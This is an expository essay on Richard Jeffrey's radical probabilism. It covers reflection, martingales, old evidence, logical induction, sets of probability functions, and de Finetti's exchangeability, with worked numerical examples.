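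A trader can exploit her if she waits. Today she sells him a $1 ticket on H for 50 cents. She also pays him 60 cents, her expectation of tomorrow's ticket price, for a contract that will pay her whatever price she puts on the ticket tomorrow. Tomorrow she buys the ticket back at that price, and the contract covers the cost. She loses 10 cents whatever that price is. The trader doesn't need to know what she might learn or how she will respond to it.

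Brian Skyrms built on this in "The Structure of Radical Probabilism" (1996). If a radical probabilist satisfies reflection at every stage, their probabilities form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value, given the history so far, always equals the present one. The standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. In "Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism" (2006), Skyrms took coherence over time as the fundamental notion and derived the martingale property without any model of how beliefs change. Additivity at a single time then follows only with extra assumptions, which reverses the usual order of argument.

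The martingale property limits how much a person can expect her opinion about H to change over her lifetime. Successive changes are uncorrelated, so the expected squares of the changes add up, and their total can't exceed pr(H) × (1 − pr(H)). For the person who starts at 0.5, the limit is 0.25. The expected square of tomorrow's change is 1/3 × 0.4² + 2/3 × 0.2² = 0.08, which leaves 0.17 for the rest of her life. A change of 0.1 or more has a square of at least 0.01, so she must expect no more than 25 such changes, however long she goes on learning.

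The martingale convergence theorem gives the stronger conclusion that the person must be certain her probabilities for H will settle down to some limit. Skyrms used it to show that radical probabilists can expect their opinions to converge even if they never become certain of any evidence. The usual proof assumes countable additivity, which extends the addition law to infinitely many alternatives. De Finetti rejected this assumption, and Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) considers what happens to convergence without it. The limit need not match the truth about H, since someone whose probability stays at 0.5 forever still satisfies reflection.

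### A foreseen loss of judgment

In 1991 David Christensen argued against reflection using an imaginary drug, LSQ, that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose someone has just taken it and expects that in an hour they will assign a probability of 0.99 to being able to fly. Reflection requires them to assign it about 0.99 now, before the drug has taken effect. This requirement is plainly wrong, although a trader could make money from anyone who violated it.

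Christensen concluded that the fault lay in the Dutch book argument. A husband and wife who disagree about the chance of rain can lose money as a couple to a trader who buys from one and sells to the other, and nobody thinks this makes either of them irrational. Christensen saw no reason to treat a disagreement between a person today and the same person tomorrow differently. The objection is awkward for anyone who, like Jeffrey, reads Dutch books as signs of inconsistency. The bettor who priced one contract at both 60 and 45 cents at the same moment was inconsistent, but someone who prices it differently on different days may just have changed their mind.

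Van Fraassen defended reflection by comparing a statement of probability to a promise. A person who says "I promise, but I probably won't do it" has undermined the promise, and in his view, a person who expresses an opinion while disowning their own future opinions undermines it in a similar way. That defence might work for opinions people take responsibility for, but nobody takes responsibility for the effects of the drug LSQ. Skyrms had a better reply. He restricted reflection to changes that the person regards as learning. Jeffrey's draft offers a useful comparison. If we suppose that 70% of the balls in an urn are green, the probability that the next one is green is 70%, whatever colours have come up so far. People who expect to learn something can give tomorrow's opinion similar authority over today's, but they have no reason to do so if they expect a drug to cause tomorrow's opinion.

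Reflection is restricted to cases of learning, but no formula separates learning from being drugged, hypnotised or worn down by repetition. As with rigidity, a person has to judge whether reflection applies, and can judge badly.

### Learning by reasoning

People also change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new. Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* presents a famous difficulty of this kind, the problem of old evidence. Scientists often count a fact E in favour of a theory H although they knew E long before anyone proposed H. But if the probability of E is already 1, then pr(H | E) = pr(H), so conditioning on E does not change the probability of H.

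Daniel Garber suggested that what raises confidence in a hypothesis H is the discovery that H implies the evidence E. A perfectly coherent person would have known this all along, so Garber relaxed coherence enough to let people be uncertain about what implies what. The discovery supports H exactly when it is more probable if H is true than if H is false. It can also count against H. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct gravitational red shift. This would lower confidence in the theory, since a theory of acupuncture with that implication is probably inconsistent and so implies everything.

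Jeffrey wanted to explain how Newton's theory gained support from the tides. He doubted that Newton knew the detailed facts about tides when he formulated the theory, but Newton knew where to find people who did. Let S be the proposition that H implies some member of a list of rival accounts of the tides, and T the proposition that H implies the true one. With help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, Jeffrey proved that T supports H under two conditions:

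- The person isn't already sure that H implies nothing false about the tides. Since T implies S, this means that pr(S) > pr(T).
- Learning S would not make the person more doubtful of H, so pr(H and S) ≥ pr(H) × pr(S).

The proof assumes that H has some positive probability and rests on the fact that a true hypothesis implies only truths. If H is true and implies some account of the tides, it implies the true one, so pr(H and T) = pr(H and S). Therefore

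pr(H and T) = pr(H and S) ≥ pr(H) × pr(S) > pr(H) × pr(T),

and dividing by pr(T) gives pr(H | T) > pr(H).

For example, let pr(H) = 0.2, pr(S) = 0.5, pr(H and S) = 0.1 and pr(T) = 0.3. Learning only that H implies something about the tides leaves H's probability at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Learning that H implies the truth about them raises it to 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, and learning that H implies a falsehood lowers it to 0. These possibilities average out to 0.2, so someone about to do the calculation satisfies reflection. The theorem also implies that T could not have raised Newton's confidence in H if he had built the known facts about the tides into it, because he would have been sure of T from the start.

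John Earman objected in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that approaches of this kind explain why someone becomes more confident in a theory on discovering that it implies a fact, but not how the fact itself can support the theory, including for people who have known about the implication for years. Howson argues that no approach in Garber's style can solve the problem in general, and that an ordinary Bayesian solution was available all along.

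In his last book, Jeffrey used a different method, which he took from Carl Wagner. By 1915, astronomers had known for decades that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the sun advances by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory can explain. Einstein then showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. Let H be general relativity and C the advance of 43 seconds. The method starts with a probability function, ur, for someone who knows neither C nor that H implies it. Learning that H implies C leaves the probability of H alone but moves all of it onto cases in which C is true. Observing C then eliminates the cases in which C is false. The odds on H end up at ur(H) : ur(C and not-H). Observation without the explanation would have given ur(H and C) : ur(C and not-H). The explanation has therefore multiplied the odds by

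ur(H)/ur(H and C) = 1 + ur(not-C | H)/ur(C | H).

Suppose ur(H) is 0.2 and C has probability 0.1 whether or not H is true. Observing C alone leaves the odds on H at 0.02 : 0.08, or 1:4. With the explanation, the odds are 0.2 : 0.08, or 5:2, which is ten times as high. This factor is 1/ur(C | H), so the less probable C was given H before the explanation, the more the explanation raises the odds on H.

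This goes some way towards meeting Earman's objection, because a student who has always known both the fact and the derivation can still ask what each contributes. But it requires a prior that perhaps no one ever held. Einstein knew about Mercury's orbit before he had the theory, and Jeffrey had refused to let Carnap start from the probabilities of someone without experience. The two cases differ, since ur has to leave out only two pieces of knowledge, and the factor depends on only one of ur's values. Jeffrey's draft also includes I. J. Good's method of finding prior odds by imagining results. If three correct guesses in a row at random digits would leave you thinking telepathy less likely than not, your prior odds on it are below 1 in 1,000. One could estimate ur(C | H) in a similar way, though two physicists might well reach different figures, and the method gives no way to tell which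 is better.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues treated learning by reasoning far more generally. They described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them as proofs come in. Its probabilities needn't be coherent at every stage, but no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the probabilities converge and are coherent in the limit. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, reads this as radical probabilism, because the probabilities can change without any new certainty to condition on. Demski also distinguishes the future results of sound reasoning, which deserve trust today, from the output of a computer that a cosmic ray has corrupted. This distinction is much like the restriction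 of reflection to learning.

One objection is that any reasoner needs a boundary at which it takes its input as given. A camera may be unreliable, but its message has to enter the system somewhere, and even logical induction takes its supply of proved theorems as given. Demski likes the idea of doing without a boundary but hasn't found a way to do so in Jeffrey's work. This may not be a problem for Jeffrey. Light has to reach the eye before a glance at a shirt can change anyone's odds, but the person doesn't need to have any belief about the light, let alone be certain of it.

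## Incomplete opinions, frequencies and the debt to de Finetti

Conditioning and probability kinematics both start from a person's old probabilities, but on many subjects people don't have any. Glymour demanded complete opinions of Bayesians, a standard Jeffrey called superhuman. If Jeffrey expected to learn the frequency of some event tomorrow and had no use for an opinion about it today, he saw no point in working one out. His account of incomplete opinions, and of how statistics can fill the gaps, comes largely from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985), who held that probability is always somebody's degree of belief.

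### How far a few probabilities reach

Suppose a person gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8, and has no view about whether both are true. The probability of "A and B" can't be more than 0.3, because A is true whenever both are. It can't be less than 0.1, because B has only a 0.2 probability of being false, so at least 0.1 of A's probability must come from cases in which B is true. If the person priced a $1 ticket on "A and B" at 5 cents, a trader could buy it from them and sell them $1 tickets on A and on B for a total of $1.10. The person would be down $1.05 and could get back at most $1.

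Every value from 0.1 to 0.3 is coherent, and Jeffrey says it is a mistake to think that a Bayesian must pick one. He relies on a theorem of de Finetti's, that probabilities for some propositions are coherent exactly when they can be extended to a probability function for all propositions. Jeffrey's 1986 paper *Probabilism and Induction* adds that coherent probabilities for a finite number of propositions either determine the probability of a further proposition or allow it any value in a certain closed interval. Jeffrey compares coherence to consistency in ordinary logic, where a set of beliefs is consistent exactly when some complete and consistent description of the world includes it. A person can have consistent beliefs without believing a complete description.

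Preferences also leave probabilities partly undetermined. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of no news is the average of the values of learning that D is true and learning that it is false, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose C and D would both be good news, but a person would be happier to learn that C is true than that D is, and sorrier to learn that D is false than that C is. D must then be more probable than C, because expected good news adds little, while learning that it is false is a large disappointment. These preferences establish only which probability is larger.

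### Sets of probability functions

Jeffrey calls a set of probability functions that represents an incomplete state of opinion a "probasition". The word echoes "proposition", because one can treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a possible world as a probability function that takes only the values 0 and 1. A probasition can also contain functions with values in between. In the example, it contains every function that gives A probability 0.3 and B probability 0.8. The person's opinion is only what all these functions have in common, and none of them is the person's real but undiscovered opinion.

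To condition a probasition on a proposition, one conditions each probability function in it. Jeffrey expected this to shrink the set in some cases, but it can also widen the range of probabilities for a proposition. If the person learns that B is true, the probability of A goes from exactly 0.3 to anywhere between 0.125 and 0.375. If they learn that B is false, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this effect dilation. It happens here because the person never had a view about how B bears on A, and now needs one.

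In a 1974 paper, the philosopher Isaac Levi also represented opinions by sets of probability functions. Jeffrey thought the representation looked the same as his own, although Levi called it un-Bayesian. But the two had different purposes. *Probabilism and Induction* describes Levi's programme as rationalistic. Levi thought that people with little evidence ought to suspend judgment between probabilities, and he gave rules for making decisions in that state. For Jeffrey, a gap is usually just an opinion that nobody has needed to form. The difference matters if someone is offered a $1 ticket on "A and B" for 20 cents, and buying it has a positive expected value under some functions in the set but not under others. Levi would compare the worst possible outcomes, so the person would keep the 20 cents. Jeffrey's rule of maximising expected utility does not settle the question, so the person has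 to form a more definite opinion or choose without one.

### Two routes from statistics

In *Updating on Statistics*, a chapter of his last book, Jeffrey (2004) compares finding probabilities that fit one's state of mind to trying on shoes. He says no overarching algorithm exists for this, but he takes two methods from de Finetti for using observed frequencies and calls them "minimalism" and "exchangeability".

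Minimalism needs only the idea of an expectation, a person's estimate of an unknown number. *Probabilism and Induction* distinguishes an estimate from a guess at the exact value, since 2.4 can be a good estimate of how many children someone has but would be a ridiculous guess. Following de Finetti, Jeffrey treats estimation as the basic notion and requires the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. A proposition's probability is the estimate of its truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A person's estimate of how many propositions on a list are true must therefore equal the sum of their probabilities. Jeffrey calls this de Finetti's law of small numbers.

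Suppose someone makes nine draws from a bag and learns that six of the first eight were red, but not which six. Their estimate of the number of reds in those eight draws is now 6, so the eight probabilities must add up to 6. If they still judge all nine draws equally likely to be red, each draw, including the ninth, has a probability of 6/8, or 3/4. They can reach this figure without having a probability for red beforehand or conditioning on anything.

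The second method starts with a full set of prior probabilities. A person's opinion about a series of draws is exchangeable if the probability of a series depends only on the number of reds, not their order. Suppose the person gives each number of reds from 0 to 9 a probability of 1/10 and conditions on six of the first eight draws being red.

- If the ninth is red, there are seven reds in all. Seven reds can come in 36 orders, and 28 of these have six reds in the first eight draws, so this case has a prior probability of 1/10 × 28/36 = 7/90.
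- If the ninth isn't red, there are six reds in all. Six reds can come in 84 orders, of which 28 fit, so this case has a prior probability of 1/10 × 28/84 = 3/90.

The odds of red on the ninth draw are therefore 7:3, a probability of 7/10.

| | Each of the first eight | The ninth |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalism, before the count | no definite value | no definite value, but equal to the others |
| Minimalism, after | 3/4 | 3/4 |
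| Exchangeable prior, before the count | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Exchangeable prior, after | 3/4 | 7/10 |

The second person initially judged all nine draws equally likely to be red but no longer does. The count fixes the average probability of red for the first eight draws, while the prior still pulls the probability for the ninth towards 1/2. With this prior, after m reds in n draws, the probability that the next draw is red is (m + 1)/(n + 2), which equals m/n only when exactly half the draws were red. The difference is small in large samples. For example, after 600 reds in 800 draws, the probability is about 0.749 instead of 0.75.

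Minimalism looks worse in small samples. After a single red draw, it would make the person certain that the next will be red. It also fails as a plan for every possible count if the person considers the nine draws exchangeable, because they would have to be certain from the start that all nine will be the same colour. Under such a plan, eight draws without a red would rule out a red on the ninth. A series whose only red comes last would then have probability 0, and by exchangeability so would any series with exactly one red. Exactly one red in the first eight could therefore occur only if the ninth was also red. But the plan gives a red ninth draw a probability of 1/8 in that case, so exactly one red in the first eight must also have probability 0. Repeating the argument rules out every total from two to eight reds.

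Jeffrey's version survives this argument because he doesn't offer a plan. It applies only if the person still judges the draws equally probable after seeing the count. In *Probabilism and Induction* he imagines estimating a person's weight by weighing someone of similar build. If you expected both people to weigh between 155 and 175 pounds and the scale reads 120, you may well decide that they aren't so similar, but the laws of probability don't determine which of your opinions to give up.

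You can use the same method to estimate how accurate an estimate is. Suppose ten people who seem similar to an eleventh weigh 150 pounds on average, and the average of their squared weights is 22,600. If you also judge that the eleventh person's squared weight has the same expectation as each of theirs, your estimate of your squared error is 22,600 − 150² = 100, which corresponds to an error of about 10 pounds. Jeffrey notes that this judgment about squared weight is different from the one about weight, and that people are less ready to make it.

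### Doing without unknown chances

Exchangeability is also the basis of de Finetti's best-known result, the representation theorem. As Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, puts it, exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events are equivalent to a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. In symbols, the probability of any particular series of n tosses with k heads is

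pr = ∫ x^k (1 − x)^(n−k) dμ(x),

where x runs from 0 to 1 and μ gives a weight to each range of values of x.

Someone who believes in objective chance would say this describes a coin with a fixed but unknown chance x of heads, and that μ is the person's opinion about x. De Finetti thought that talk of unknown probabilities made no sense. On his reading, the person just has the averaged opinion on the left-hand side, which is about the tosses alone. If μ is uniform, the probability of n heads in a row is 1/(n + 1), and after six heads in eight tosses, the probability of heads on the next is 7/10, as in the bag example. A believer in chance and a follower of de Finetti would make the same predictions and learn at the same rate.

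The theorem requires beliefs about a sequence that could go on forever. If a bag holds one red ball and one black, two draws without replacement are exchangeable, but no mixture of coins makes a second red impossible after a first. For finite series, the equivalent is a mixture of draws from urns without replacement. Exchangeability is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Someone who starts from the uniform prior, sees heads and tails alternate for a hundred tosses and keeps conditioning will still give the next toss a probability of 1/2. De Finetti offered a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, one form of which accounts for how often each outcome follows the other. But a person must have adopted it before the tosses began. A radical probabilist who notices the pattern late can stop judging the order irrelevant.

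A believer in chance can reply that people consider tosses exchangeable only because they think the coin has the same chance of heads each time. The theorem doesn't refute this, since it shows that the two descriptions agree but not which explains the other. Jeffrey was relaxed about the matter. He writes in his last book that a thumbtack's shape presumably gives one side a better chance of landing up. He says that if it lands point up in 6 of 20 tosses, you might take the chance of that outcome to be about 30%, but you might well adopt 30% as your probability for the next toss "whether or not you do that".

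Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, counts this book among the works that follow de Finetti in explaining chance by symmetries in belief. He notes that the idea is popular among some statisticians and philosophers but is not widely accepted, and that science textbooks generally ignore it. Radical probabilism does not depend on this idea, since a person can believe in objective chances and still have no certain evidence about them.

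The theorem also misled the statistician I. J. Good, according to Jeffrey. Good objected that probasitions have artificially sharp boundaries, since they admit 0.1 for "A and B" but exclude 0.099. An obvious remedy is to give some members of the set more weight than others. Good feared that the weighted average of the members would then become the person's single, definite opinion, so he proposed sets of weightings, then sets of those, and so on. Jeffrey replied that the weights can represent how willing the person is to act on each function, and needn't measure the probability that it is the right one. The average may not even be in the set. For example, if every member treats coin tosses as independent, a first head leaves the probability of a second unchanged in each member, but raises it from 1/2 to 2/3 in their uniform average. Jeffrey still thought Good's higher levels might sometimes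 be necessary.

### What Jeffrey kept and what he changed

Jeffrey worked on de Finetti's philosophy for more than a decade. He published "De Finetti's Probabilism" (1984), "Reading *Probabilismo*" (1989) and "Unknown Probabilities" (1996), and translated de Finetti's 1931 essay *Probabilismo* into English with M. C. DiMaio and Maria Carla Galavotti. *Probabilism and beyond* (1996) traces the roots of radical probabilism to de Finetti and Ramsey.

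Jeffrey's main debt to de Finetti is the idea that the laws of probability are the only universal rules of opinion. De Finetti told the Second Berkeley Symposium that the subjective theory was extreme only in ignoring restrictions that other theories demanded. Philosophers had hoped to justify probabilities by induction from experience, but de Finetti thought that probability needs no such basis and that induction derives from it. Jeffrey applied this to Hume's problem of why anyone should expect unobserved things to resemble observed ones. Someone who judges the nine draws equally probable and knows the count would be incoherent not to expect a resemblance.

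It is less clear how far this made de Finetti a radical probabilist. He did not think that people must have probabilities for everything, and his own theorem provides a way to reason without them. But *Probabilism and Induction* contrasts Jeffrey's "looser course" with de Finetti's drive to express uncertainty by definite probability functions. Jeffrey thinks this drive is why de Finetti turned to exchangeability in the third chapter of a 1937 paper, after proving the law of small numbers in the second. De Finetti's solution to Hume's problem in the third chapter starts from a complete prior and updates it by conditioning. On this evidence, Jeffrey found a rejection of foundations in de Finetti, but not freedom from a single rule of updating.

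Jeffrey and de Finetti also disagreed about countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected partly because it rules out a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Each ticket would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal numbers can't add up to 1. Jeffrey accepted the principle and extended his Dutch book argument about the sages to an infinite list of sages.

### Does anything coherent go?

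If coherence is the only universal requirement, a critic can object that people may believe whatever they like. The critic in *Probabilism and Induction* asks why anyone estimating a person's weight should bother to weigh someone similar when they could pick 132 pounds and be confident in it. Jeffrey compares this to the claim that if God is dead, everything is permitted. If there was never a God, people's morality had some other source all along, and it doesn't vanish when they find this out. In the same way, nobody needed a law of rationality to stop them from choosing weights arbitrarily. Jeffrey could say "132", but he doubted that he could believe it.

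The critic can also say that Jeffrey assumes what he has to prove. The scale provides information about the first person, but the judgment that the second weighs about the same is only an opinion. Jeffrey answers that reading a scale and judging that two people weigh about the same are both acquired skills. More people can read a scale, and they do it more uniformly. As the "goy" example shows, statistics can't replace the second kind of skill. Such expertise is also local. People consult different experts about horses, the weather and uranium, and the laws of probability give these experts a common language.

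The idea of skill also suggests an answer to Zynda's first challenge in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, that probabilities can't be subjective if some are better than others. An estimate of someone's weight is subjective, but a scale can show that one person estimates better than another. This answer works well for weights and weather forecasts, but less well for the probability of life on Mars, where nobody has a record of successes.

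The second challenge is that decision theory offers no guidance if it only requires people to act on whatever opinions they have. Zynda thinks Jeffrey can meet this challenge too. The theory does offer some guidance, since someone who gives A a probability of 0.3 but would pay 40 cents for a $1 ticket on "A and B" has to change something. In Jeffrey's view, working through the consequences may also show people that they had misidentified their own opinion. But someone whose opinions are coherent and foolish needs advice from somebody who knows the subject, which the theory can't provide.

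Objective Bayesians hold that someone who knows only that it rains on 70% of days should give rain a probability of 0.7, and that someone who knows nothing about the weather should give it 0.5. Jeffrey thinks 0.5 may be reasonable in the second case, as it may be for an unfamiliar thumbtack, but isn't compulsory. The philosopher Henry Kyburg rejected such default values and argued that known frequencies determine how far a person's evidence supports a proposition, often only to within an interval. Someone might know that 49% of births are girls, know nothing else relevant, and still put the probability that the next child is a girl at 0.9. Kyburg can say that this person has made a mistake, even if their probabilities are coherent. Jeffrey can say only that he wouldn't make that judgment and that hardly anyone would.

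Kyburg still has to exclude goys, so he needs restrictions on which groups count, and somebody has to judge those restrictions reasonable. His theory has the advantage that people who accept the restrictions can check one another's probabilities. Jeffrey leaves the judgment of what is reasonable to the people conducting an inquiry. They can dismiss what none of them is inclined to believe, and where two of them really disagree, they count both sides as reasonable. He admits that they would get nowhere if their opinions varied too much, but thinks this is rarer than "romantics" suppose. His answer does not protect against bad judgment shared by the whole group.

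Philosophers have widely rejected the most permissive forms of subjectivism. De Canson argues in *Why Subjectivism?* that subjectivists and their critics disagree less about which norms of rationality are true than about what rationality is, and that subjectivism is attractive on a conception of rationality that the critics overlook. Jeffrey's conception differed from the critics'. He thought the laws of probability were meant to help people explore the consequences of their own or other people's opinions, and he did not expect them to keep anyone from temptation.
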